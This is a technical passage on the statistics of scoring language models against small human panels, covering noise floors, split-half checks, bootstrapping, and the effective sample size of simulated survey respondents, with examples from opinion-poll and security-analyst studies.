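The estimate doesn't show what the missing views are or how many there are. It is also imprecise for a panel of 20, with a standard error of about ten percentage points in this example. Like the formula above, it assumes that the respondents are a random sample. If people with a certain view tend to ignore surveys, the estimate could be too low.

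### Sorting a few people into groups

The number of views that only one person expressed depends on how the organiser groups the answers. If she decides that the two lone researchers are making the same point, the Good-Turing estimate falls from 10% to zero. If she decides instead that the two researchers she had grouped together are making different points, it rises from 10% to 20%.

Sorting people by algorithm can still be unstable when groups are small. OvertonBench's algorithm assigns people to the group whose average votes are closest to their own. Each member contributes a twentieth of that average in a group of 20 and half in a group of two. If one person in a small group changes a few votes or drops out, the average can shift enough to move other people in or out of the group.

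Small groups make the coverage score unstable too. If the strong dissenter who gave the assistant's list a 3 had given it a 5, her group's average would have risen from 3.5 to 4.5 and coverage from 0.60 to 0.80.

OvertonBench has this problem even with about 60 people per question. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3's answer covered one of the six groups, and that group had only one person in it. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered the coverage threshold from 4 to values between 3.6 and 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but typically five of the 28 pairs of models changed order.

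An earlier version of the benchmark had 100 participants and 30 political questions, with about ten people per question. In that version, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that o4-mini had the highest coverage and Gemma 3-27B underperformed. With about 60 people on each of 15 of those questions, o4-mini still led, but Gemma was close to average. The difference in panel size may explain Gemma's change, but so could the change in questions.

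Ignoring groups of one would make the scores steadier but would often exclude rare views, since a view held by 5% of experts has two or more supporters in only 26% of random panels of 20. An advantage of a small panel is that all 20 experts can read and vote on each other's statements, whereas OvertonBench's participants saw only some of them. The organiser could also ask the experts to check the groups, and could report the coverage score under more than one reasonable grouping.

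### Real views that nobody on the panel holds

Suppose an assistant names all seven views in the imagined field. A typical panel of 20 includes supporters of only five or six of them. PluralEval's precision score would count the rest as mistakes, so this perfect answer would average about 0.82. The answer that names only the four most common views would average about 0.96.

A tester who looked only at precision would therefore prefer the less complete answer. Recall corrects for this, because the complete answer always has a recall of 1. OvertonBench has no precision score, so it doesn't penalise the extra views, but it gives no credit for them either. It also wouldn't penalise views that the model had made up.

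In the *Boston Review* forums, only 27.6% of the arguments that models produced when asked for variety overlapped substantially with any writer's argument. Some of the rest may still be arguments that people hold. In one *New York Times* debate, on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, a model argued that sterilisation gets in the way of human connection. None of the nine writers made that argument, but it would be surprising if nobody held it. Other unmatched arguments may have no supporters at all, and nine essays aren't enough to distinguish them from arguments that people do hold.

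A tester can do better by checking each unmatched view before counting it as an error, either by looking for a published paper that defends it or by asking the panel whether anybody in the field holds it, not just whether they hold it themselves. Experts can misjudge how common a view is, as Bourget and Chalmers found with philosophers, but remembering one colleague who holds it is much easier. If a panelist can name such a colleague, that would settle the matter. It is weaker evidence if 20 panelists say nobody holds the view, particularly if they all work in the same part of the field.

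## Subgroups of twenty people in American polls

A small panel also gives imprecise estimates of how common each view is, even for the views it does include. Large polls have the same problem with narrow subgroups. The Pew Research Center surveys the same few thousand Americans repeatedly, in rounds called waves, and a single wave includes only about thirty Black Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared eight language models with hundreds of such groups, some with as few as 20 people. Having so many groups let them check their statistics in ways that are impossible with one panel of experts, though most of their methods can also be applied to a panel.

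### The groups and the models

The study used 15 waves of Pew's panel from 2017 to 2021, each with 67 to 128 questions and between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents. Members of a group shared one, two or three features out of age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. A group was included for a question if at least 20 of its members had answered it. There were up to 1,791 groups per question, 1,355 of them defined by three features.

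Each model received a description, such as a Black Republican, and had to divide 1,000 imaginary people who fit it among the answer options. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used total variation distance to compare these counts, called a verbalised distribution, with the real group's answers.

GPT-4o-mini, the model they studied most fully, had an average error of 0.212 for groups with one feature, 0.238 for groups with two and 0.269 for groups with three. Some of the error came from its overuse of the "Refused" option, which it gave for 5.1% of its simulated people, compared with 0.7% of real ones. Without that option, its error for single features fell to 0.168. GPT-5.5, which answered only two of the waves, had errors about a third lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions.

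### Two identities in the prompt, one in the answer

Rennard and Xypolopoulos mainly wanted to know whether a model that is told two things about a person uses both, and they tested this by looking at the pattern of the model's errors. Suppose a question has three options. When told only that people are Black, a model overstates the first option by ten points and understates the second by ten. When told only that they are Republican, it overstates the second by ten and understates the third by ten. If it uses both facts about Black Republicans, its errors should be roughly the sum of these, so it would overstate the first option by ten points and understate the third by ten. If its errors look like those for Black people alone, it has probably ignored the party.

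For each pair of features, the researchers checked whether the model's errors were closer to the errors for one of the features or to the sum of the errors for both. They measured closeness with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of errors have the same pattern, whatever their size. The errors were closer to those for a single feature in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 79.1% for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5, so newer models did no better. With three features, the errors were closest to the full sum in at most 10% of cases.

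This test makes sense only if real groups combine in the same additive way, and they nearly do. For example, the difference between Black Republicans and the whole country is close to the difference for Black people plus the difference for Republicans. That may not hold for experts, because the combined effect of being a theorist and working at a company could be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

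Models also kept the feature that mattered more to the real group's answers only 53% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50% to 52%, and they dropped race and religion too often. A tester who asks an assistant about "theorists at companies" should therefore also ask about theorists and company researchers separately, to see whether the combined answer just repeats one of the separate answers.

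GPT-4o-mini's answers were already wrong for groups defined by a single feature, though, so ignoring a feature wasn't the main cause of the models' inaccuracy. Adding up its single-feature answers gave an error of 0.247 for pairs of features, slightly worse than the 0.238 from its direct answers. Adding up the real single-feature answers gave an error of 0.062.

### Null baselines

A win rate of 78% or a similarity of 0.9 is hard to interpret without a null baseline, the score that an uninformative method would get on the same test. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the errors for each pair with the errors for a random, unrelated feature, and the median similarity was 0.84. The sum of the two relevant features scored 0.94 and the better single feature 0.96, only 0.10 and 0.12 higher. The unrelated feature scored so well because a model makes many of the same mistakes whichever group it is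 describing. When the researchers removed the errors the model made for an average American, the baseline fell to 0.28.

They also worked out what win rate to expect under each explanation, using artificial pairs with known answers built from GPT-4o-mini's real errors and the random variation between its runs. When the errors added up, a single feature still won 40.3% of the time, because the better of two candidates often wins by luck. When the model used one feature, that feature won 84.3% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's real win rate was 78.4%, which is 87% of the way from 40.3% to 84.3%.

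Total variation distance needs baselines too. In the study by Meister and colleagues, putting all the weight on each group's most common real answer gave a distance of about 0.71, nearly twice that of an even split. A test with experts could add a shuffled baseline, which compares the model's answer to each question with the panel's answers to a different question on the same scale. If shuffling hardly changes the distance, the model has probably learned that experts tend to tick "agree" but little about their views on particular questions.

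### What a perfect model would score

A perfect model, one that states the field's exact shares, would score the noise floor on average over all the panels that chance could have produced. Rennard and Xypolopoulos derive the floor in three steps:

1. If *n* people answer at random and a share *p* of the field favours an option, the panel's share for it varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).
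2. This variation roughly follows a normal curve, so the average absolute gap between the panel's share and the field's is the standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.8.
3. Averages can be added even when the quantities are related, as the shares of different options are. So add the average gaps for all the options and halve the total.

The result has the same form as the discretisation error, but the random draws now come from the field instead of the model:

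noise floor ≈ ½ Σ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / π*n*)

A normal curve could be a poor approximation for very few people. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, use an exact formula for the average gap, which makes it possible to check. For five equally common answers, the floors are:

| People on the panel | Approximate floor | Exact floor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.326 | 0.328 |
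| 20 | 0.178 | 0.175 |
| 40 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The approximation is good enough even for six people. Over hundreds of questions of this kind, a perfect model's average distance from a panel of 20 would settle at about 0.17. Adding questions doesn't lower this floor. Halving it takes four times as many people, which is easy for a pollster but often impossible in a small field.

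The 20 lie-detection researchers split 10%, 20%, 15%, 40% and 15%, which gives a floor of 0.17. This is how far the field's true shares would be from such a panel on average. The assistant's stated percentages were 0.10 from the panel, which is below the floor, so the panel can't detect an error of this size. An even split across the options scored 0.20, which is also compatible with chance, so the panel can't show that the assistant's answer to this question is better than an uninformed guess. The panel can rule out answering "agree" every time, which scored 0.60.

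A perfect model's score also varies around the floor, with a standard deviation of about 0.065 for this panel, so a score above 0.30 would be unusual. Berend and Kontorovich also prove a more cautious limit that doesn't need the normal approximation. Changing one person's answer can move the total variation distance by at most 1/*n*, so the chance of exceeding the floor by more than *t* is at most *e* to the power −2*nt*². For 20 people, the chance of exceeding it by more than 0.27 is at most about 5%.

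Weighting the answers raises the floor. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the size of an unweighted panel with the same precision as a weighted one. It divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example, two company researchers out of 20 respondents stood for 30% of the field. By Kish's formula, that panel is as precise as an unweighted panel of about 14, which raises the floor from 0.17 to 0.20. Weighting reduced precision even more in the Pew data, where 100 respondents were equivalent to only 50 to 56 unweighted ones.

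Twenty people can still be a better guide to a population than a model. In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) asked six models to play people from four countries and answer 15 questions from the World Values Survey. They drew small random samples of real respondents and checked whether the sample or the model came closer to the survey's average answer. A single respondent was closer 47.5% of the time, and the average of 16 respondents was closer more than 86% of the time. The samples came from the same survey used as the benchmark, so they had none of the nonresponse bias that a panel of volunteers may have. The comparison also used averages, which can match even when the spread of opinion is wrong.

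### The split-half check

A formula for the noise floor could be wrong if real respondents differ from the random draws it assumes. The split-half check tests this without requiring the true shares. It divides the panel at random into two halves and measures the distance between them. Both halves come from the same population, so any distance is due to chance.

Two random halves of a panel should be twice as far apart as the full panel is from the field. Each half has half as many people, which multiplies the noise by √2, and comparing two noisy halves multiplies it by √2 again. For the 20 lie-detection researchers, two halves of ten should differ by about 0.34 on average, twice the full panel's floor of 0.17. A tester should average over many random splits, because a single split could easily give 0.2 or 0.5.

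Rennard and Xypolopoulos split every group of at least 40 people in half and found that the halves differed by 1% to 2% more than the formula predicts. For smaller groups, down to 20 people, they used simulated samples and found that the formula was at most 4% too high. A perfect model would therefore score about 0.15 when compared with 20 people on a question with four equally common answers.

The halves were 0.079 apart for one feature, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. The researchers report GPT-4o-mini's error as 1.8 to 2.7 times these distances. These ratios understate the model's relative error, because the distance between halves is twice the noise in the full group's answers. GPT-4o-mini's error is roughly four to five times the error a perfect model would have. This estimate is rough because the model's errors include groups of 20 to 39 people, which were too small to split.

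Splitting the panel also shows how high a model's correlation with the human results can be. Some tests score a model by whether it ranks questions correctly, such as from most to least divisive, and noise in the human ranking limits the score of even a perfect model. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) estimated this limit from 1,000 random splits of its respondents. If the two halves have a correlation of *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full sample as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and a perfect model would score about the square root of that. For the study's measure of differences by ideology, *r* was 0.35, so the full sample's reliability is about 0.52 and a perfect model would score about 0.72.

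One model had a correlation of 0.47 with half of the respondents on this measure, higher than the 0.35 between the two halves. The model hadn't outperformed people. Its predictions lack the sampling noise present in each half, so the correlation between halves isn't an upper limit on a model's correlation with either half.

Even large surveys can contain considerable sampling noise. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) split the respondents in each society and found that this noise made up about a fifth of the variation between societies' average answers. A model that predicted every society's true average perfectly would therefore have seemed to understate how much societies differ.

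The check can't detect nonresponse bias, which skews both halves in the same way, so they still agree with each other.

### Why subtracting the floor is only approximate

It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from a model's total variation distance and call the rest the model's error. This works for a perfect model but not for others. Take a yes-or-no question that splits the field evenly, with 20 people on the panel. The floor is 0.088. The averages over all possible panels are:

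| Model's share for "yes" | True distance from the field | Average distance from the panel | After subtracting the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.088 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.034 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.312 |

When the model's answer is 90%, almost every panel falls below it. Chance moves panels closer to the model's answer about as often as it moves them further away, so noise adds nothing to the average distance and there is nothing to subtract. In the middle row, subtracting the floor removes about two thirds of the model's real error.

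On average, the true distance lies between the raw score and the raw score minus the floor. A report on a small panel can give both as rough bounds, though the true distance for a single question may fall outside them by chance.

In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's raw data, models seemed worst at simulating unusual people, such as Republican atheists. But unusual groups have few respondents, so their answers are noisier. For Republican atheists, the raw error was 0.277 and the estimated noise was 0.099, which leaves 0.178, less than the average for typical groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos concluded that models are no worse at simulating unusual people than typical ones.

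However, subtraction removes too much from noisy groups, so it could hide a real difficulty with unusual groups. Their second check gives better evidence because it used only groups of at least 100 people and subtracted nothing. Unusual groups were no harder in that check either. The raw pattern is still a good warning for tests on experts. If six people answer one question and 40 answer another, a model will appear to do worse on the first even if it is equally accurate about the field's opinion on both.

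### The exact correction for squared distance

Squared distance doesn't have this problem. For one option, write the gap between the panel and the model as the model's true error plus the panel's noise. Its square is

(error + noise)² = error² + 2 × error × noise + noise²

The noise averages zero, so the middle term does too. The last term averages *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, regardless of the model's answer. The sum of these last terms over the options adds (1 − Σ*p*²)/*n* to the squared distance on average.

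The field's shares *p* are unknown, and putting the panel's shares in their place gives a figure that is slightly too low. One minus the sum of the squared panel shares is the chance that two random picks from the panel disagree. But the same person could come up twice, and people always agree with themselves. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* compensates for this exactly:

corrected squared distance = Σ(panel share − model share)² − (1 − Σ panel share²)/(*n* − 1)

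Suppose 20 experts split 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 over five options (40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%), and a model gives each option 20%.

- The squared distance is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.10.
- The squared panel shares add up to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.30.
- The correction is (1 − 0.30)/19 = 0.037.
- The corrected distance is 0.10 − 0.037 = 0.063.

Noise alone would therefore produce more than a third of the apparent error. The corrected figure still has a standard error of about 0.05, so one question of this kind is weak evidence against the model.

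Rennard and Xypolopoulos used squared distance to measure how far real groups differ from the whole country, and found that groups defined by three features differ 2.5 times as much as groups defined by one. They divided by *n* rather than *n* − 1, which adds about 0.002 to the result for a group of 20 people. That is about a quarter of their figure of 0.0082 for single features. The excess shrinks with the square of the group's size, to less than 0.0001 for 100 people.

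A corrected distance can be negative, although a true distance can't, because it is an estimate. The assistant's percentages for the lie-detection researchers had a squared distance of 0.010, and the correction for that panel is 0.039, which gives −0.029. The tester should keep negative values when averaging over questions, because setting them to zero would push the average back up.

The correction also depends only on the panel, so on any given question it subtracts the same amount from every model's squared distance and can't change which of two models did better. Total variation distance doesn't come with that guarantee, but it is easier to explain. A sensible report would give total variation distance alongside its floor, and use the corrected squared distance for averages over questions and comparisons between panels of different sizes.

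### When much of the field answers

The formulas so far assume that the panel is a tiny part of the field. If all 150 lie-detection researchers answered the survey, chance would have no role in who was on the panel, and the noise floor would be zero. When *n* people out of *N* answer, the finite-population correction multiplies the noise floor by

√((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1))

For 20 people from a field of 150, the factor is 0.93, and the floor falls only from 0.17 to 0.16. If the field had 30 people, the factor would be 0.59 and the floor 0.10. The amount subtracted from the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − *n*/*N*. In the example above, this amount falls from 0.037 to 0.032 in a field of 150, which gives a corrected distance of 0.068. In a field of 30, it falls to 0.012, which gives 0.088.

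Small fields therefore have one advantage over national populations. Twenty of America's 260 million adults provide little evidence of national opinion, while surveying 20 of a field's 30 researchers leaves only ten whose views are unknown. But this reduces the sampling noise only if the 20 are a random selection. If the missing ten stayed away because they dislike the method, the panel could be badly wrong even with a noise floor near zero.

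The correction is right if the test is about what these 30 people think. If the tester wants to know how researchers of this kind tend to think, including those who will join the field next year, statisticians treat the existing field as a sample from a larger imaginary one, called a superpopulation, and leave the correction out. It is also worth leaving out if people would give different answers on another day, since surveying everybody doesn't remove that kind of noise.

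### Resampling people as well as questions

Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated their analysis separately on odd-numbered and even-numbered waves, and the results held up in both halves. For GPT-4o-mini, a single feature won 77.8% of the time in one half and 78.9% in the other. The halves are not fully independent, because Pew surveys the same people repeatedly. The researchers point out that 84% of the respondents in the smaller half were also in the other. The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on particular questions or dates, but it is much weaker evidence that other people would have produced the same result.

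A panel of experts has the same problem in a more severe form, because usually all 20 people answer every question. Their 600 answers to 30 questions would not be 600 independent pieces of evidence. If three of the 20 are unusually pessimistic, they will pull the results of many questions in the same direction. Asking another 30 questions would not fix this, because the same three people would answer them too.

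A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data at random, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the result changes. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied how to do this for data with rows and columns, such as customers and films. For experts and questions, the steps are:

1. Draw 20 people at random from the panel, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
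2. Draw 30 questions in the same way.
3. Recalculate the average score, using only the drawn people's answers to the drawn questions.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the results.

Owen gives formulas for how wrong other methods can be. Suppose the result is simply the panel's average answer, on a scale where individual answers have a variance of one. Let lasting differences between people account for 10% of that variance, differences between questions for 20%, and everything else for 70%. The standard errors are then:

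| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Treat all 600 answers as independent | 0.041 |
| Resample questions only | 0.089 |
| Resample people and questions | 0.127 |
| True value | 0.113 |

Treating the answers as independent makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is. Resampling only the questions is better but leaves out the variation that would come from a different panel. Resampling both questions and people gives a standard error that is slightly too large, which is safer than one that is too small. The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exactly right for data of this kind. If the tester cares only about these 30 questions, she can keep them fixed and resample only the people.

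Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect on real ratings, using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. From these they simulated two models, one that matched the raters and one with 30% of its answers scrambled, and tested whether they could tell the two apart. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the score, the *p*-value was 0.019 when they drew new raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept track of who had rated what. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, so ignoring the raters' identities made the evidence look stronger than it was.

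They also tried different ways of dividing a fixed number of ratings between people and conversations. For Jensen-Shannon distance, the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result was 1,000, with 100 people each rating ten conversations. Few small fields can supply 100 people, and giving fewer people a longer questionnaire is a poor substitute.

When the score is a distance, resampled scores are too high on average, because drawing 20 people from a panel of 20 adds sampling noise a second time. In the example with the panel split 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, the corrected squared distances of the resampled panels would average 0.10 instead of the original 0.063. The tester should therefore take only the spread from the resampled scores and put the interval around the original corrected score.

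The model can be a third source of noise. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos gave GPT-4o-mini the same prompts four times, its answers to the same question differed by 0.119 on average between runs. These differences averaged out over hundreds of thousands of comparisons and hardly affected their overall results, but they could matter a lot in a test with 30 questions. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the bootstrap to three or more sources of variation, so a tester can resample the model's runs along with the people and the questions. It makes sense to average enough runs that the panel is the main source of uncertainty.

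## Security analysts: six and twenty experts, and models as stand-ins for more

Organisations with large computer networks often run a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks and decide which alarms are real. These analysts are hard to survey because they have little spare time and many can't discuss their work. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could answer in their place. They compared the models' answers with those of six analysts, with a published study of 20 and with eight annual industry surveys.

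The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash and two small Llama models, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo for the annual surveys. They ran at default settings without web access, and each model repeated each task ten times.

### Six analysts and their simulated counterparts

The researchers found the six experts through professional contacts. Two were managers, two analysts and two specialists, and they worked in healthcare, finance, government, energy and telecoms. They filled in a questionnaire about AI tools in their work. Each model received background details for six matching personas and answered as all six in each run, so ten runs produced 60 simulated respondents per model.

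Giarimpampa and colleagues then reduced the ten runs to one answer per persona, with a different method for each type of question:

| Type of question | How ten runs became one answer | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one option | Most frequent answer | Share of questions with the same answer |
| Tick all that apply | Most frequent set of ticks | Jaccard and Hamming similarity |
| Rate from 1 to 5 | Median rating | Absolute difference between medians |

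Jaccard similarity is the number of options that both respondents ticked, divided by the number that at least one of them ticked. Hamming similarity is the share of all options on which the two respondents match, including those neither ticked. One question lists eight capabilities that a centre may have. If an analyst ticks detection, response and reporting, and a model ticks detection, response, prevention and automation, the Jaccard similarity is 2/5, or 0.40. The Hamming similarity is 5/8, or 0.63, because it also counts the three options that neither ticked as matches.

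The six analysts disagreed on every type of question. A model's answers for the same persona overlapped only partly from run to run, and different models rarely agreed. Models and analysts also agreed little, with an agreement score of zero in most cases.

Those zeros are hard to interpret. Giarimpampa and colleagues shuffled the answers at random to see how much agreement chance would produce. After shuffling, agreement between different models was also zero for the first two types of question. But two random answers to a yes-or-no question match half the time, so a baseline of zero seems too low.

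Matching individuals is also a poor test of distributional pluralism. If a field splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, a model that reproduced that spread perfectly would match a random analyst 30% of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), less than the 40% for a model that always gave the most common answer. Giving the model background details might raise both figures, but two managers with similar careers can still disagree.

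Keeping only the most frequent answer from ten runs also hides some of a model's variation. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time for every persona. Its most frequent answer will then be "yes" for about 90% of personas, if coin tosses settle the ties. This might explain part of the reduced variance that Giarimpampa and colleagues report. They also describe the models' opinions as homogenised, meaning that the personas tended to give similar, moderate answers. Different models rarely agreed, so that uniformity must be mostly within each model.

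Six people are enough to show that a profession disagrees, but not in what proportions. If none of the six chooses an option, as much as 39% of the field could still favour it, since a random panel of six would miss an option that popular 5% of the time. The noise floor for six people is also high, at about 0.33 on a question with five equally common answers. The finding that models disagree with each other needs no human data, so it is much more reliable than a ranking of the models by how close they are to the profession would be.

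### Twenty practitioners and two measures of distance

The 20 practitioners come from *99% False Positives* (2022), in which Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied how analysts deal with alarms. Only the percentages for the whole group were available, so each model simulated a group of 20, ten times over. Giarimpampa and colleagues compared the shares using Jensen-Shannon divergence and chi-square divergence, which for each option takes

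(model's share − panel's share)² / panel's share

and adds up the results. They converted both into scores on which 1 means identical, using 1 − JSD for the Jensen-Shannon divergence and 1/(1 + χ²) for the chi-square divergence.

Each model produced nearly the same distribution in all ten runs. By the Jensen-Shannon score, the models looked close to each other and to the practitioners. The chi-square score showed large mismatches for most models and ranked them quite differently.

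An invented question shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 practitioners split 10, 6, 3 and 1 over four options (50%, 30%, 15% and 5%):

| Model's distribution | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon score (base 2) | Chi-square score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 25% for each option | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Most common answer every time | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

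The model gets a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.94 even though it gives the rarest answer four times its real share. An even split, which requires no knowledge of the field, scores 0.91, while a model that matched the field's exact shares would average only about 0.97 against panels of this size. A score is therefore hard to interpret without those two figures.

The chi-square score is lower because it divides each squared error by the panel's share alone. The rarest option contributes 0.45 of the first model's total of 0.55. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each share with the average of the two distributions. The model's inflated figure raises that average, which reduces the penalty.

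However, the 5% in this example is one person. If she had chosen the third option instead, the panel's share for the fourth would be zero and the chi-square divergence would be infinite. A tester could replace the zero with a small number such as 1%, but the chi-square score would still fall from 0.65 to 0.21, while the Jensen-Shannon score would fall only from 0.94 to 0.88. Such zeros would be common, because panels of 20 often miss rare views.

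A version of chi-square that divides by the model's share is easier to check against chance. For a perfect model, the average of this statistic is exactly the number of options minus one, divided by the number of people. With four options and 20 people, the average is 3/20, or 0.15, which corresponds to a score of 0.87. With six people, the average is 0.5 and the score drops to 0.67.

Giarimpampa and colleagues argue that the mismatch must be systematic because the models' answers barely changed between runs. Repeating the runs rules out chance in the models' answers, but not in who was on the panel. In the invented example, the noise floor is about 0.14, so even the first model's distance of 0.20 could easily be due to chance.

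The finding that the models are stable therefore still holds, as does the warning that a high Jensen-Shannon score is weak evidence of accuracy. The models probably get the proportions wrong, given how they perform against polls of thousands of people, but showing this with these 20 experts would require errors well above the noise floor on many questions. Even then, the result might not hold for the rest of the profession.

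### Surveys from 2017 to 2025

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, publishes an annual survey of security operations centres. Giarimpampa and colleagues used the surveys from 2017 to 2025, except 2020's, which was missing from the SANS archive. They asked the models to state percentages for each year's questions, again ten times.

The Jensen-Shannon scores against the practitioners were low every year and changed little. Runs of the same model were closest to each other, different models were further apart, and models and practitioners were furthest apart. Scores were no better for surveys from before a model's training cutoff than for later ones, so there is no sign that the models had memorised the published results.

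Sampling noise is probably a smaller problem here than with six or 20 people. A survey with 400 respondents, for example, has a noise floor of about 0.04 on a question with five equally common answers. Nonresponse bias could still distort the trend, because some of the apparent change in the profession may come from differences in who replied each year.

Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models don't track changes in the profession over time, but the distances between the models' answers and the survey results can't show this alone. Suppose the share of centres that use some tool rises from 40% to 60%. A model that answers 50% both times misses the change, and its distance from the survey stays at ten points. If another model's answer rises from 20% to 40%, it matches the change exactly, yet its distance also stays constant, at 20 points. A better test would compare the change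 in the model's answer with the change in the survey's.

The researchers also looked at the answers themselves and found that the models' distributions stayed largely the same while the practitioners' shifted. This is better evidence for their conclusion.

### Adding simulated answers to a small panel

Because simulated answers cost almost nothing, an organiser may be tempted to add them to a small panel, which can make a wrong estimate look precise. Suppose half the profession trusts AI tools, and so do ten of the 20 analysts on her panel. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 72%, which is wide but contains the true value. If she adds 1,000 model-generated answers, 70% of them "yes", the combined estimate is 70%, with an interval from 67% to 72%. The new interval is much narrower but excludes the true value of 50%.

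The effective sample size of the simulated answers is the number of independent human respondents who would give as much information. A rough way to calculate it is to ask how many people would have the same typical error as the model. With *n* people, the average squared error of a share *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the model is off by *d*, the two are equal when

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here that is 0.25/0.04, or about six people. The model would be as informative as six people whether it answered a hundred times or a million. If it were off by only five points, it would be as informative as 100. But the organiser can't calculate *d* without knowing what the profession thinks, which is what she was trying to find out.

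Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate the number from other questions whose human answers are already known. For yes-or-no questions, the method works like this:

1. Collect a set of similar questions that many people have answered.
2. For each one, draw *k* simulated answers and put an interval around their average. Its margin is 1.96 × *s* × √(*C*/*k*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and *C* is a number above one that widens the interval.
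3. Count how often the human average falls outside the interval.
4. Raise *k* until this happens on more than 2.5% of the questions, and keep the last value before that. Dividing it by *C* gives the number of people the model is worth.

The misses increase because a larger *k* narrows the interval around the model's average rather than the public's. For example, if the true share is 40% and the model's average is 60%, the interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated answers and misses the true share with about 18 or more.

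The aim is for intervals to miss the true share at most 5% of the time, but the limit on observed misses is 2.5% because the human averages are noisy too. When an interval misses the true share, there is about a 50% chance that the human average lies even further from the interval, in which case the interval misses it too. The true miss rate is therefore at most about double the observed rate.

Huang and colleagues compare a model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. In their analogy, the model contains a fixed number of people picked at random from the population, and one of them answers each query. More queries reveal more about those people, but nothing about anyone else. The method estimates how many people are inside.

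They applied it to eight models. On 385 questions from OpinionQA, which is built from Pew polls, GPT-4o did best and was worth about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to simulate pupils' right and wrong answers, no model was worth more than about 20. The number of people a model is worth therefore depends heavily on the subject, and neither figure applies to security analysts.

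The figure of 58 is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't mean that GPT-4o's average is as accurate as a poll of 58 people. Huang and colleagues establish the link to a number of people for yes-or-no questions, while the poll result concerns average opinion on a scale from −1 to 1. Their experiments also used a more cautious interval than the one above. With *C* set to 2, 58 people correspond to 116 simulated answers, which have a margin of about 0.55 by the cautious formula if their standard deviation is 0.5. The ordinary margin for 58 real people with the same standard deviation is 0.13.

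A small field rarely has enough data to use the method. With *m* known questions, its guarantee can weaken by up to √(2/*m*). A 95% guarantee could therefore fall to 69% with 30 questions, and limiting the drop to five points takes 800. These are worst-case figures, and the intervals in the experiments came close to their target level or exceeded it. But those experiments had at least 400 human answers to each poll question and at least 100 to each mathematics question.

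With only 20 human answers per question, the panel's average would often fall outside the interval because of noise in the panel itself. By a normal approximation, the method would rate even a perfect model as equivalent to only about five people when *C* is 2. An organiser with hundreds of well-answered questions from the same field would have little need for simulated respondents.

### Panels made of many models

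Asking several different models adds few independent opinions if the models make the same mistakes. Two studies have measured how few, using language-labelling tasks rather than expert opinion. In most of these tasks, the labeller reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree about the answer, and the datasets have 100 human labels for every item.

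Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 such items to nine models from seven developers and counted an error whenever a model's label differed from the human majority's. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kish's work on survey samples also gives a formula for correlated votes:

effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation)

For nine models this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As the number of models grows, the result approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so a hundred models with the same correlation would still be worth fewer than three votes.

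All nine models got the same 51 items wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Choosing models from different developers helped little, since each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason first made their errors slightly more alike.

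Some correlation is normal, because hard items mislead people too. By the same formula, ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset, which is still about twice the figure for the models.

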